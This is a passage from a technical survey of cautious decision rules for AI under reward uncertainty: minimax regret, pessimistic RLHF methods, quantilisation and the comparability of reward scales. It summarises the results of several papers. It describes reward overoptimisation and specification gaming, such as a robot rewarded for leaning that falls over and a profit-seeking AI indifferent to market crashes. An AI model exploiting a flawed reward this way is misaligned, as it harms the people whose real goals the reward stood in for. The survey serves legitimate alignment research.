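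In a second test, the system divided computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret was close to zero after 200 questions. The regret method's questions covered only 12% of the combinations, while those from a method guided by the worst-case policy covered 68%.

The simulated people in these tests never made mistakes. With real people, a single wrong answer could remove the true reward from the feasible set and void the guarantee. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

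In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh use regret to choose questions but not to decide what is safe. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the others involve opening a door or moving boxes that might contain something fragile. The robot treats any side effect the person hasn't approved as forbidden. It may ask one question about a limited number of side effects, and it picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most that a different question could have improved its route. A bad choice of question can therefore make the robot slower, but can't lead it to do something forbidden.

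### Regret around a learned reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply minimax regret to language models. They start from one learned reward model instead of a list of candidates. For a given prompt, the model assigns the possible responses scores r̂₁, r̂₂ and so on. The ambiguity set contains every list of scores whose absolute differences from these add up to at most δ. They first define the set over probability distributions of rewards, using Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. They then prove that only the average reward matters, which reduces the set to the lists of scores described above.

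Let πᵢ be the probability that the policy gives response i. An adversary who wants to minimise the policy's value spends the whole of δ on lowering the score of its most likely response, so

worst-case value = average of r̂ under π − δ × largest πᵢ

An adversary who wants to maximise regret can do so by raising the score of one response, k. The best available score becomes r̂ₖ + δ, but the policy's own average rises by only δπₖ. Choosing the most damaging k gives

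worst-case regret = δ + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − average of r̂ under π

The adversary therefore targets a response that scores well but that the policy seldom gives.

The policy that minimises this regret has a form called water-filling. For some threshold t, it gives each response except the top-scoring one probability (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ if its score r̂ᵢ is above t, and zero otherwise. The top-scoring response gets the remaining probability. As δ grows, the threshold falls and more responses receive some probability.

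Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. The threshold t satisfies (3 − t) + (2 − t) = 2, so t is 1.5. The first response gets a probability of 1.5/2, or 75%, and the second gets 0.5/2, or 25%. The worst-case regret is 2 + 1.5 − 2.75 = 0.75, compared with 1 for always giving the first response. The table shows the probability each method gives to each response.

| δ | Minimising worst-case regret | Maximising worst-case value |
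|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 75%, 25%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 4 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 6 | 56%, 39%, 6% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Both methods start to hedge when δ passes 1 and add the third response when δ passes 5. But the worst-case-value method splits the probability equally between the responses it uses, while the regret method still gives more to those with higher scores.

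Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy's true average is at least as high as the worst-case-value policy's. If the scores above are exactly right and δ is 2, the regret policy averages 2.75 and the worst-case-value policy averages 2.5. However, this assumption rules out overoptimisation, which occurs when the top-ranked response is overrated. If the first response is actually worth 1, the regret policy averages 1.25 and the worst-case-value policy averages 1.5.

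### Training with a regret bonus

The training algorithm modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the scores before this comparison. In the simplest version, the sampled response with the highest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ gets a bonus of δ. In the three-response example, when the policy nearly always gives the first response, the three values are close to 1, 2 and 0, so the second response gets the bonus and becomes more likely. When the policy gives the first response 75% of the time and the second 25%, their values tie at 1.5, and the policy has reached the water-filling solution.

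A language model has too many possible responses to list, and the one that should get the bonus may not be in the sample. The final version therefore splits the bonus among responses, giving more to those with higher r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ. The algorithm has no KL penalty, but this version raises δ as the KL divergence from the reference policy grows, because the reward model is probably less accurate further from familiar behaviour.

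Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters for 300 updates, with five runs of each method. A separate reward model supplied the gold reward, and the proxy agreed with it on 85.7% of held-out pairs. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, as an improvement over the starting model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to predict rewards.

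| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Regret, shared bonus and growing δ | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The advantage of regret over worst-case value is smaller than the gap between 1.43 and 0.79. The worst-case-value method used a fixed δ and had no shared bonus, so the simpler regret method, at 1.17, is probably the fairer comparison. That version still did much better than worst-case value but worse than GRPO and PPO, which don't account for uncertainty, so the improvement over ordinary training depended on the refinements.

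Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to tune their method, and developers couldn't observe a peak in gold reward in practice. A variance penalty on an ensemble reached only 1.00, but the ensemble's five members were small models of different types, so this is weak evidence against the penalty. When they switched to a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, the methods performed similarly. It is not known whether the gains would carry over to much larger language models or to human judges.

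### When unchosen options change the choice

Critics object that regret depends on which options are available, including those the rule rejects. In the running example, B wins only because A is available. Without A, the best scores under V1 and V2 fall to 7 and 5, C's largest regret falls from 8 to 5, and B and C tie.

Adding a bad option can also change which option minimax regret picks. Suppose the system discovers an action E that scores 30, 0 and −200. Averaging, the worst-case rule and minimax regret all reject it. But its score of 30 raises the largest regrets to 23 for B and 28 for C, while A's stays at 21, so minimax regret now picks A. An option that scored −200, −200 and 30 would make it pick C. Halpern and Leung give the example of a delivery robot that has fallen down some stairs and stops to count its broken cupcakes. If it could also take a gamble with twice the stakes of carrying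 on, it would carry on without checking, even though it would reject the gamble.

Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly best in at least one scenario, someone can design a decoy that makes that option win. They worry that firms could exploit this when bidding for public projects. An AI that generates its own options might create a decoy by accident, if one far-fetched plan made a risky plan look acceptable. They also prove that a continuous rule based on regrets can ignore irrelevant options only if it is equivalent to averaging with some set of probabilities.

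Minimax regret can even make pairwise choices cyclic. If three value models score X at 2, 2 and 2, Y at 0, 3 and 3, and Z at 1, 1 and 4, minimax regret selects X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. In the argument for averaging, a trader could supposedly exploit this kind of cycle.

Defenders reply that only some options have this effect. Under Halpern and Leung's axioms, adding an option can't change the ranking of the others if, under every hypothesis, some existing option is at least as good. E matters because V1 scores it above every other option, and it would have no influence if V1 scored it at 9. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts a similar axiom for a version of minimax regret in which a plan made before seeing evidence still looks best afterwards. This reply is less reassuring for learned reward models, because optimisation finds overrated responses, which could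 change the ranking of the others as E does.

Another option is to measure regret against the median action instead of the best one. Extreme scores influence this version less, and Anderson and Zachary note that their decoy result doesn't apply to it. In the running example, this version picks B with or without E.

### The cost of computing regret

Xu and Mannor (2009) showed that finding the policy with the lowest maximum regret is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. The worst-case rule takes much less computation for the same problems. But Regan and Boutilier (2010) argue in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* that the adversary's rival policy must be optimal for some feasible reward, so an algorithm can ignore all the others. Given a list of these policies, their new method took about a tenth as long as their earlier one on small random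 problems.

Making the list can still be slow. In problems with 64 states, it took about a second when the reward depended on two unknown numbers and 22 hours when it depended on eight, as the average number of policies on the list rose from 2 to about 6,100. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) presents a method orders of magnitude faster, but its running time still grows in proportion to the number of policies. Regan and Boutilier's earlier work included a faster approximate method with an average error well under 10%, and an approximate answer is often enough for choosing the next question.

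Wang and colleagues avoid the search by treating each complete response as a single action, for which the adversary's best move has a simple formula. Their exact solution also assumes that the policy can set its probabilities separately for each prompt. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training can only approximate that solution.

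## The case for distrusting rewards that the feedback does not cover

The rules in the previous sections need either a list of candidate value models or a limit on how wrong the scores could be. Many systems have only one reward model, trained on feedback that covers some kinds of response thoroughly and others hardly at all. A simpler form of caution is to lower scores more when less feedback supports them, or to limit optimisation where feedback is sparse. Researchers call this pessimism, a term from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns only from a fixed set of records.

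Suppose the system in the running example has only V1, which scores A at 10, B at 7 and C at 2. Without V3, it has no sign that A might be worth −20. But it can use the number of comparisons in its feedback, which is 4 for actions like A, 25 for actions like B and 100 for actions like C. If it subtracts 12 divided by the square root of that number from each score, A falls to 4, B to 4.6 and C to 0.8. Doing nothing stays at 0 because it is the zero point. The system therefore picks B, which now has the highest score.

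### Coverage and the lower confidence bound

A score lowered in this way is a lower confidence bound, which is an estimated reward minus an allowance for uncertainty about it:

lower bound = r̂ − λ × u

Here r̂ is the estimated reward, u measures its uncertainty, and λ sets the degree of caution. Designers usually aim for a bound that the true reward is very likely to exceed.

Suppose people rate responses directly, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 around the true quality. Response X averages 5.2 over 4 ratings, and response Y averages 5.0 over 100, so the standard errors of these averages are 1 and 0.2. With λ = 2, subtracting two standard errors from each average gives lower bounds of 3.2 for X and 4.6 for Y, so Y ranks higher despite its lower average.

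If X and Y are the only options, choosing Y looks like a mistake, because X has a 58% chance of being better when nothing else is known. The case for the lower bound is stronger when a system searches through many responses. Suppose 100 other responses are each truly worth 4, with a standard error of 1. The highest of their estimates will average about 6.5, above Y's 5.0, although all of them are almost certainly worse than Y. Subtracting two standard errors leaves 4.5, just below Y's 4.6. With 10,000 such responses, the highest estimate would average about 7.9, and subtracting two standard errors would leave 5.9, still above Y's 4.6. The number of standard errors subtracted therefore has to grow with the number of responses searched.

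Averaging can also favour Y, because ordinary inference already lowers unreliable scores. But averaging requires knowing how good responses usually are, including the strange ones that optimisation finds, while the lower bound requires knowing only the size of the errors.

Coverage is the extent to which the feedback includes the responses that a policy would give. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measure it for a single prompt by

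C = sum over responses of (policy's probability)² / (probability in the data)

A larger C means worse coverage. If three responses make up 60%, 39% and 1% of the data, C is 1.7 for a policy that always gives the first and 100 for one that always gives the third. Guarantees for ordinary methods depend on the worst C of any policy, here 100, because these methods could choose the third response if it is overrated, even when the first is best. Guarantees for pessimistic methods depend only on the C of the policy they are meant to match. The error typically scales with the square root of C/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so reaching the same error takes about 60 times as much feedback when C is 100 as when it is 1.7.

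### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out the theory for comparisons. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features φ, such as the numbers in the last layer of a pretrained language model. Ordinary training finds the weights θ̂ that make the recorded choices most probable (maximum likelihood). Their method instead considers every set of weights within a certain distance of θ̂ and values each policy by the worst of them. This minimum has an exact formula:

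θ̂ · (φ − v) − f × √((φ − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − v))

The first term is the estimated reward and the second is the allowance. φ is now the average features of the policy's responses, f is the size of the set of weights, and the matrix Σ records how much the compared responses differed in each feature. The small constant λ keeps the inverse defined. Suppose the responses differ by one unit of accuracy in 100 comparisons and by one unit of humour in one comparison. The allowance is then ten times as large for a unit of humour as for a unit of accuracy. If the true weights are in the set, the bound holds for every response at once, so the allowance depends on the number of features and not on the number of responses the system searches.

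The reference vector v is necessary because comparisons only give information about differences between responses. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first feature. Without v, uncertainty about that weight would make the allowance enormous, even though the weight doesn't affect which response is better. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as v.

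They proved that if the data cover the best policy, the pessimistic method's shortfall from that policy shrinks, with high probability, in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They also constructed a four-action problem in which ordinary maximum likelihood falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however large n is, while the pessimistic method's shortfall shrinks towards zero.

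More data might not correct an overestimated reward. Suppose a response appears in only one comparison, and its true reward is one point lower than its rival's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it still wins 27% of the time. When it wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score the model allows, and thousands of comparisons between other responses do nothing to correct this.

The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. It weakens quickly as the range of rewards grows, because comparisons provide little information about the size of large gaps. The bound contains a factor of about 150 if rewards can range from -5 to 5, and about 22,000 if they can range from -10 to 10. Zhu and colleagues note that the method may not be directly usable when the reward model is a full neural network. They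 see their analysis as a justification for rougher substitutes, including the KL penalty.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, kept the weighted sum and applied the idea to best-of-n. Their method, pessimistic best-of-n, picks the response whose reward has the highest lower bound. They trained a reward model on about 33,800 comparisons from PRISM, allowing for some raters being more reliable than others. The uncertainty in the rewards was often large. For example, two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183.

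They then compared ordinary and pessimistic versions of four selection rules, using 20 to 128 responses per prompt. The pessimistic version earned a higher gold reward in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the gains were small, at 0.7% to 2.2% for plain best-of-n. Pessimism also did not prevent overoptimisation. The gold reward of the pessimistic choice fell from 299.8 with 40 responses to 249.7 with 128, and that of the ordinary choice fell by a similar amount.

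### An adversary that chooses the reward

A neural network has no convenient set of plausible weights, but an adversary can search for a pessimistic reward. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, look for the policy π that maximises

min over r of [η × (average r under π − average r under a baseline − β × KL(π ‖ reference policy)) + loss of r on the comparisons]

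The adversary chooses a reward function r that makes the policy look bad relative to the baseline, but it is penalized for every recorded choice that r fails to predict. Lowering a response's score therefore incurs a large penalty when a thousand comparisons support a high score, and no penalty when the data contain nothing like that response. Cohen's adversary makes the same kind of trade-off when it builds a pessimistic world model. The constant η sets the weight on the policy's lead over the baseline relative to the fit to the data.

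Training two networks against each other is difficult, but Liu and colleagues found a way to avoid it. Under certain conditions, the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference, so the policy can respond to the reward instead of the other way round. The best response to a reward r, given the KL penalty, is

π(y) = reference probability of y × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π(y) / reference probability of y) + β log Z. The best penalised reward the policy can achieve is β log Z. Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels this term and leaves −β log π(baseline response), plus a constant. The whole objective becomes

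loss on the comparisons + ηβ × average of −log π(baseline response)

When the reward is written in terms of π, the first part is the objective of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The second part is ordinary imitation of the baseline responses. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the data as the baseline. Letting an adversary choose the reward therefore has the same effect as adding an imitation term to the DPO objective.

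In one example, three responses, a, b and c, have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which a person preferred a to b. A model can minimize the DPO loss by never giving b, however it splits the remaining probability between a and c. A model trained with DPO might therefore give c half the time, although nobody judged c. Training the model to imitate the preferred response instead moves all the probability to a.

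Liu and colleagues proved that the adversarial method's shortfall from any covered policy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. They assume that the adversary could choose the true reward and that rewards have a known limit. Swapping the maximum and minimum also requires the set of rewards to have a convexity-like property, for example that any blend of two rewards in the set is also in the set. The set of rewards that neural networks of a fixed size can represent need not have this property.

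### When the source of the data is unknown

Liu and colleagues need a baseline that the comparisons cover well, and χ²PO, another pessimistic variant of DPO, assumes that the reference policy produced the responses. But in practice, developers often train on responses from other companies' models. Some responses in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, come from GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

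Barla and colleagues deal with this in PEPO, a method that splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a cautious version of DPO on each. Each response then gets the lowest probability that any of the resulting models assigns to it, after a correction that makes the models comparable. If one model gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The second response ends up most likely because both models give it a reasonable probability. To draw a response without calculating every probability, the system samples one from a single model and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that model's own probability. This takes two attempts on average in the example, and more when the models disagree more.

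The guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the policy to be matched, and it doesn't require knowing where the data came from. But the proof applies only to a finite list of prompts and responses, with a separate probability for each. The number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which makes it far too large for whole paragraphs of text. The proof also requires many models. For ten prompts, five possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, it requires 30.

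In practice, two or three models were enough, and using more eventually hurt performance because each had less data to learn from. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. With a Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons at its best point, compared with 70.7% for χ²PO and 69.7% for DPO with imitation at theirs. With a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. These results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain them. Barla and colleagues consider the most important open question to be whether a guarantee can cover both general language models and unknown data.

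### Pessimistic reward fine-tuning

Most of these methods still penalise movement away from the reference policy. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that this is unnecessary if the reward model is already pessimistic. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to minimise

(average r of best-of-n responses chosen by r − average r of reference responses) + β × loss on the comparisons

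At each step, the current reward model r picks the response it scores highest out of 64 for each prompt. Training then lowers the scores of the picked responses relative to the reference responses, as far as it can without predicting the recorded choices much worse. A response picked for its real quality should resemble ones that people preferred, which makes its score harder to lower than that of an overrated response. Best-of-n sampling simplifies the procedure because picking by r gives the highest average r of any method that chooses from the same responses. The best such policy for a new reward model therefore requires no further training.

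Xu and colleagues proved that best-of-n with the resulting reward does about as well as best-of-n with any other reward, provided the data cover the policy it is compared with. Like Liu and colleagues, they assume that the model can represent the true reward.

The experiments tested the method on summaries of online posts, using language models with a billion parameters. A larger model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. With 64 samples, best-of-n had a win rate of 32.0% using the ordinary reward model and 39.2% using the pessimistic one. The improvement was 9.8 points with 16 samples but only 2.6 with 128, and the ordinary model's results were still improving at 128 samples. Overoptimisation had therefore not yet begun to make best-of-n's results worse, so the gain must have come from better selection at moderate n.

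Reinforcement learning was a harder test. The table shows win rates after PPO training, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, while the pessimistic one produced its best result. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic model lowered the win rate by 4.8 points, which suggests that using both was too cautious. But the best results with the two reward models differ by only 0.6 points, so the experiment shows that pessimism can replace the KL penalty, not that it is much better.

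The theorem doesn't cover this result. Best-of-64 sampling can move behaviour by a divergence of at most 3.2 from the model it samples, while PPO moved it by 114. PET's adversary had trained only against best-of-64 responses, so the proof doesn't explain why its low scores remained reliable for PPO's much more distant responses.

On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET with PPO scored 98.3, against 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. DPO did worse on both tasks with Liu and colleagues' imitation term than without it, scoring 93.5 on the reviews and 34.0% rather than 38.8% on the summaries. A guarantee against overoptimisation evidently doesn't ensure a better result on a particular task. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models on a few tasks.

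### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity directly, using prediction error. Curiosity methods in reinforcement learning reward an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. Their method does the reverse and subtracts the prediction error from the reward.

The method records the activity of one inner layer of an ordinary reward model as it processes a response. It trains a smaller network to predict this activity on typical responses from the language model, which requires prompts but no human judgements. The smaller network should predict well on responses similar to its training data and badly on others, so its squared error serves as the uncertainty u. The system scores each response by the lower bound r̂ − λu and keeps the one with the highest score.

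They trained the small network only on prompts from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder maths problems in MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generates 512 responses to each question.

| Selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
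|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty to the reward model raised accuracy by 9.6 points. But using the penalty alone to pick the most typical response, without the reward model's score, did almost as well. On the other two tests, the penalty alone did better than the combination, and on BIG-Bench Hard it got twice as many answers right.

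The penalty helps because this language model's typical answers are right more often than the ones a poor reward model selects, although it does not directly measure correctness. When the reward model's preferences are misleading, giving them any weight does harm, and subtracting the penalty removes only part of that harm. The BIG-Bench Hard result is evidence for ignoring a bad reward model rather than combining it with a measure of uncertainty. Designers would need to know how bad the reward model is before choosing λ, and they might not know this for a new kind of task.

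Some of the benefit may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer near the top of a thousand responses, although the answer didn't follow the required format. The combined score ranked that answer 996th and moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

### Quantilisation

Quantilisation leaves the reward unchanged and limits how strongly it is optimised, whereas the methods above correct the reward and then optimise it without limit. Jessica Taylor, who also designed the reduced-impact rule, proposed quantilisation for AI whose objective leaves out something that people care about. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s announcement of her work, gives the example of an AI whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

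A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider acceptable, such as the plans of human traders. It ranks the actions by the objective and picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to their base probabilities. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If the actions have a hidden cost that averages k under the base distribution, then

average hidden cost of the quantiliser ≤ k/q

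Suppose one trading plan in 100,000 would crash the market, at a cost of 10,000, so the average hidden cost k is 0.1. The table uses invented profits for the top plans and subtracts the greatest possible hidden cost.

| Share q | Average profit | Greatest hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (copying the traders) | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 1% | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 100 | −89 |

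A q of 10% gives the best guarantee here. A maximiser would take the most profitable plan and lose 10,000 if that plan caused the crash.

Quantilization is a version of the worst-case rule in which the candidates are all the cost functions with an average of at most k, so nobody has to list them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee over this set. Best-of-n has a similar limit. It can only choose a response that appears in the sample, so it raises the probability of any response by a factor of at most n, and the average hidden cost is at most nk.

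In the running example, suppose people would choose A 1% of the time, B 9%, C 40% and nothing 50%. A quantiliser with q at 10% that ranks these options by average score picks A 10% of the time and B 90%. If V3 is correct, the quantiliser's expected score is −5.6, compared with −20 for always picking A, but it still has a 10% chance of scoring −20.

The bound applies to whole plans. If a system quantilises each of ten steps separately with q at 10%, a plan could become ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. The bound also assumes that hidden effects are costs. Carey showed that if they can be benefits of any size, a low average cost no longer rules out frequent disasters, because large hidden benefits elsewhere could offset them. In that case, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. If hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits do not, either full optimisation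 or pure copying has the best guarantee.

Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated games, and they beat full optimisation in all of them. In one game, the optimiser was supposed to make a robot hop forward but had been rewarded for leaning, so it leaned until it fell over. This was the only game in which a quantiliser, with q at 1%, clearly beat copying the human players. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one where the guarantee applied. The theorem assumes exact knowledge of the base distribution, but Carey's systems had to learn it from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations.

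Nobody knows k for a cost that nobody has thought of, which makes q hard to choose. One answer is to measure how accurate the value model is on ordinary behaviour and derive q from that. Suppose true value runs from 0 to 1, and tests on actions that training didn't use show an average error of at most 0.02. Treating this error as the hidden cost gives an average error of at most 0.02/q for the quantiliser. If the predicted values of ordinary actions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top share q averages 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed true value is

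1 − q/2 − 0.02/q

The guarantee is highest at q = 0.2, where it equals 0.8, compared with 0.48 for copying. Reducing the error to 0.005 lowers the best q to 0.1 and raises the guarantee to 0.9. Designers who know more accurately what people want can therefore optimise harder, and they can calculate how much harder. The same approach works for a value model that outputs a probability distribution, although the best policy then sometimes isn't a quantiliser, because it also leaves out top-ranked actions with very uncertain values. However, the tests have to use the same kind of behaviour as the base distribution, and a distribution narrow enough to test well may contain few actions that are much better than average.

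### Whether unfamiliar means bad

Critics of all these methods object that an unfamiliar response may be excellent. A coverage-based penalty lowers the scores of a brilliant new idea and a dangerous one equally if the feedback contains nothing like either. Xu and colleagues' results support this objection for the KL penalty, since their best summaries came from a policy very far from the reference.

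Defenders can accept that many unfamiliar responses are good. They claim that high scores for unfamiliar responses are less reliable, and that a search for high scores will find the overrated ones first. The objection therefore depends partly on the empirical question of whether a given measure of unfamiliarity picks out responses that the reward model overrates. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's inner layer with a random network, so that the penalty measured novelty more generally, the best final accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.0% to 74.9%. This suggests that novelty is a much better warning sign when measured by the features that the reward model itself uses.

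Yu and colleagues also found that this measure is sensitive to the size of the prediction networks. Larger networks matched the reward model's inner layer more closely, with about half the error of the small ones, but led to slightly lower accuracy. They suggest that the larger networks also learned to predict unusual responses, which then no longer stood out.

Pessimism would have a drawback even with a perfect measure of coverage. The guarantees are for performance close to that of policies the data cover, so if the feedback includes only mediocre answers, a pessimistic system may do no better than the best of them. Zhu and colleagues point out that their formula can also identify the pairs of responses that past comparisons cover worst, which would be the most informative pairs to show people next.

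More feedback helps only if people judge the new cases correctly. In the running example, A lost to B because only 4 comparisons involved actions like A, which gave A an allowance of 6. Suppose the system collects 10,000 such comparisons, but the people making them never notice the harm that V3 describes. The allowance shrinks to 0.12 and A's lower bound rises to 9.88, so the system picks A.

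## Whether the candidates' scores can be compared

Nearly every rule in the previous sections assumes that a score of 5 means the same thing under V1 as under V3. Human feedback rarely establishes this. Changing a value model's zero point or scale preserves its ranking of the actions but can change which action a rule selects. The table shows what happens when only V3's scores change.

| Change to V3's scores | Averaging | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret |
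|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | C | B |
| Add 10 | A | B | B |
| Multiply by 0.1 | A | C | A |
| Multiply by 2 | B | C | C |

Adding 10 to all of V3's scores raises every action's average by 1 and leaves every regret unchanged, so averaging and minimax regret still make the same choices. But B's score under V3 rises from −4 to 6, so B's lowest score is now 5, under V2, which is higher than C's lowest score of 2. The intermediate rules have the same weakness. CVaR over the worst 20%, the variance penalty with λ at 0.5 and the entropic rule with β at 1 all switch from C to B.

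Multiplying V3's scores by 0.1 reduces A's largest regret from 21 to 2.1, so minimax regret picks A. Doubling the original scores instead raises B's largest regret to 10, so minimax regret picks C, whose largest regret is 8. Doubling also lowers A's average to 4.4 and B's to 4.9, so averaging picks B.

The worst-case rule picks C at every scale because C is the only action that scores above 0 under all three value models, and multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. When several actions score above 0 under every model, scale can also affect this rule's choice. If two value models score one action at 4 and 1 and another at 2 and 2, the rule picks the second action. Multiplying the second model's scores by 5 makes the rule pick the first.

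### What feedback leaves open

Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity in the reward function harmless for a particular use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that use. Best-of-n with a single reward model meets this condition, because adding a constant to the model's scores or doubling them doesn't change which response ranks first. Taking the minimum of several reward models doesn't meet it, since each model's scores may be shifted by a different constant.

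The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model fits the comparisons equally well if all its scores for one prompt rise by 3 and all its scores for another fall by 7. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore say that the minimum and median of several such models' scores are meaningless unless training fixes the constants.

The formula provides a common unit, since a gap of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time, whichever value model is correct. But these gaps don't measure how much is at stake, and the unit disappears if people never make mistakes. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that multiplying someone's rewards by a positive number doesn't change their best policy, so observing that policy can't reveal the scale of the rewards.

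### Choosing a zero point

An appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al.) shows that worst-case planning depends heavily on the choice of zero point. If designers shift the features so that one of two actions always scores 0, the robot picks that action unless every set of weights in its sample prefers the other.

The same happens in the running example. Setting A, B or C to 0 under every value model makes the worst-case rule pick that action. Doing nothing is the exception, because all three value models score C higher. Choosing a zero point therefore means choosing a default action, which the system departs from only if every value model scores the same alternative higher.

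Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three reference points. The first gave the robot's starting position a score of 0 under every set of weights, so a very uncertain robot would tend to stay put. The second gave a score of 0 to the average features of the routes that the written reward produced in training, so an uncertain robot would try to reproduce that mix of terrain.

The third compared each route with all the others by subtracting

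log of the sum of e^(score) over every available route

When one route is clearly best, this quantity is close to the highest available score, so the third method resembles minimax regret. In the running example, the quantity is 10.05 for V1, 8.05 for V2 and 1.32 for V3. After subtracting these numbers, the lowest scores are −21.3 for A, −5.3 for B, −8.0 for C and −10.0 for doing nothing. The worst-case rule then picks B, as minimax regret does.

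The second reference point did best in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a route like those in training. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation. This one would probably work less well in a place where every route of that kind was blocked.

Taylor's reduced-impact design sets the status quo's score to 0, which assumes that people would find the status quo acceptable. Her guarantee that the chosen action scores no worse than the status quo under any value model depends only on the signs of the scores, so it holds at any scale. The choice among acceptable actions does depend on scale. In the comments on *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI*, jimrandomh proposed a rule that starts out closer to a sum and approaches the minimum as the AI gains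 resources. That might keep the AI from spending all its effort on one value model, but a sum needs a common scale even more than a minimum does.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero point during training. They add a penalty to the usual loss:

η × average of (score of preferred response + score of rejected response)²

Here η is a small positive number. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 sum to 202.5, so the penalty pushes them towards 0.75 and −0.75, which have the same gap but sum to 0. If people compare one response with several others, the sums can't all be 0, and a large η would shrink the gaps between scores.

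This remedy assumes that the average of the compared responses is equally good under every value model. In the running example, if people compared every pair of actions equally often, a small penalty would shift each model's four scores to average 0, and the worst-case rule would pick B. If they compared only C with doing nothing, the rule would pick C. The result therefore depends on which comparisons people happened to make. The penalty also hides whether a value model rates every response to a prompt as bad.

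Reward models that learn from ratings of individual responses, such as labels for toxicity or factual accuracy, don't have this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues combine them without adjustment. But this requires raters to use the labels consistently.

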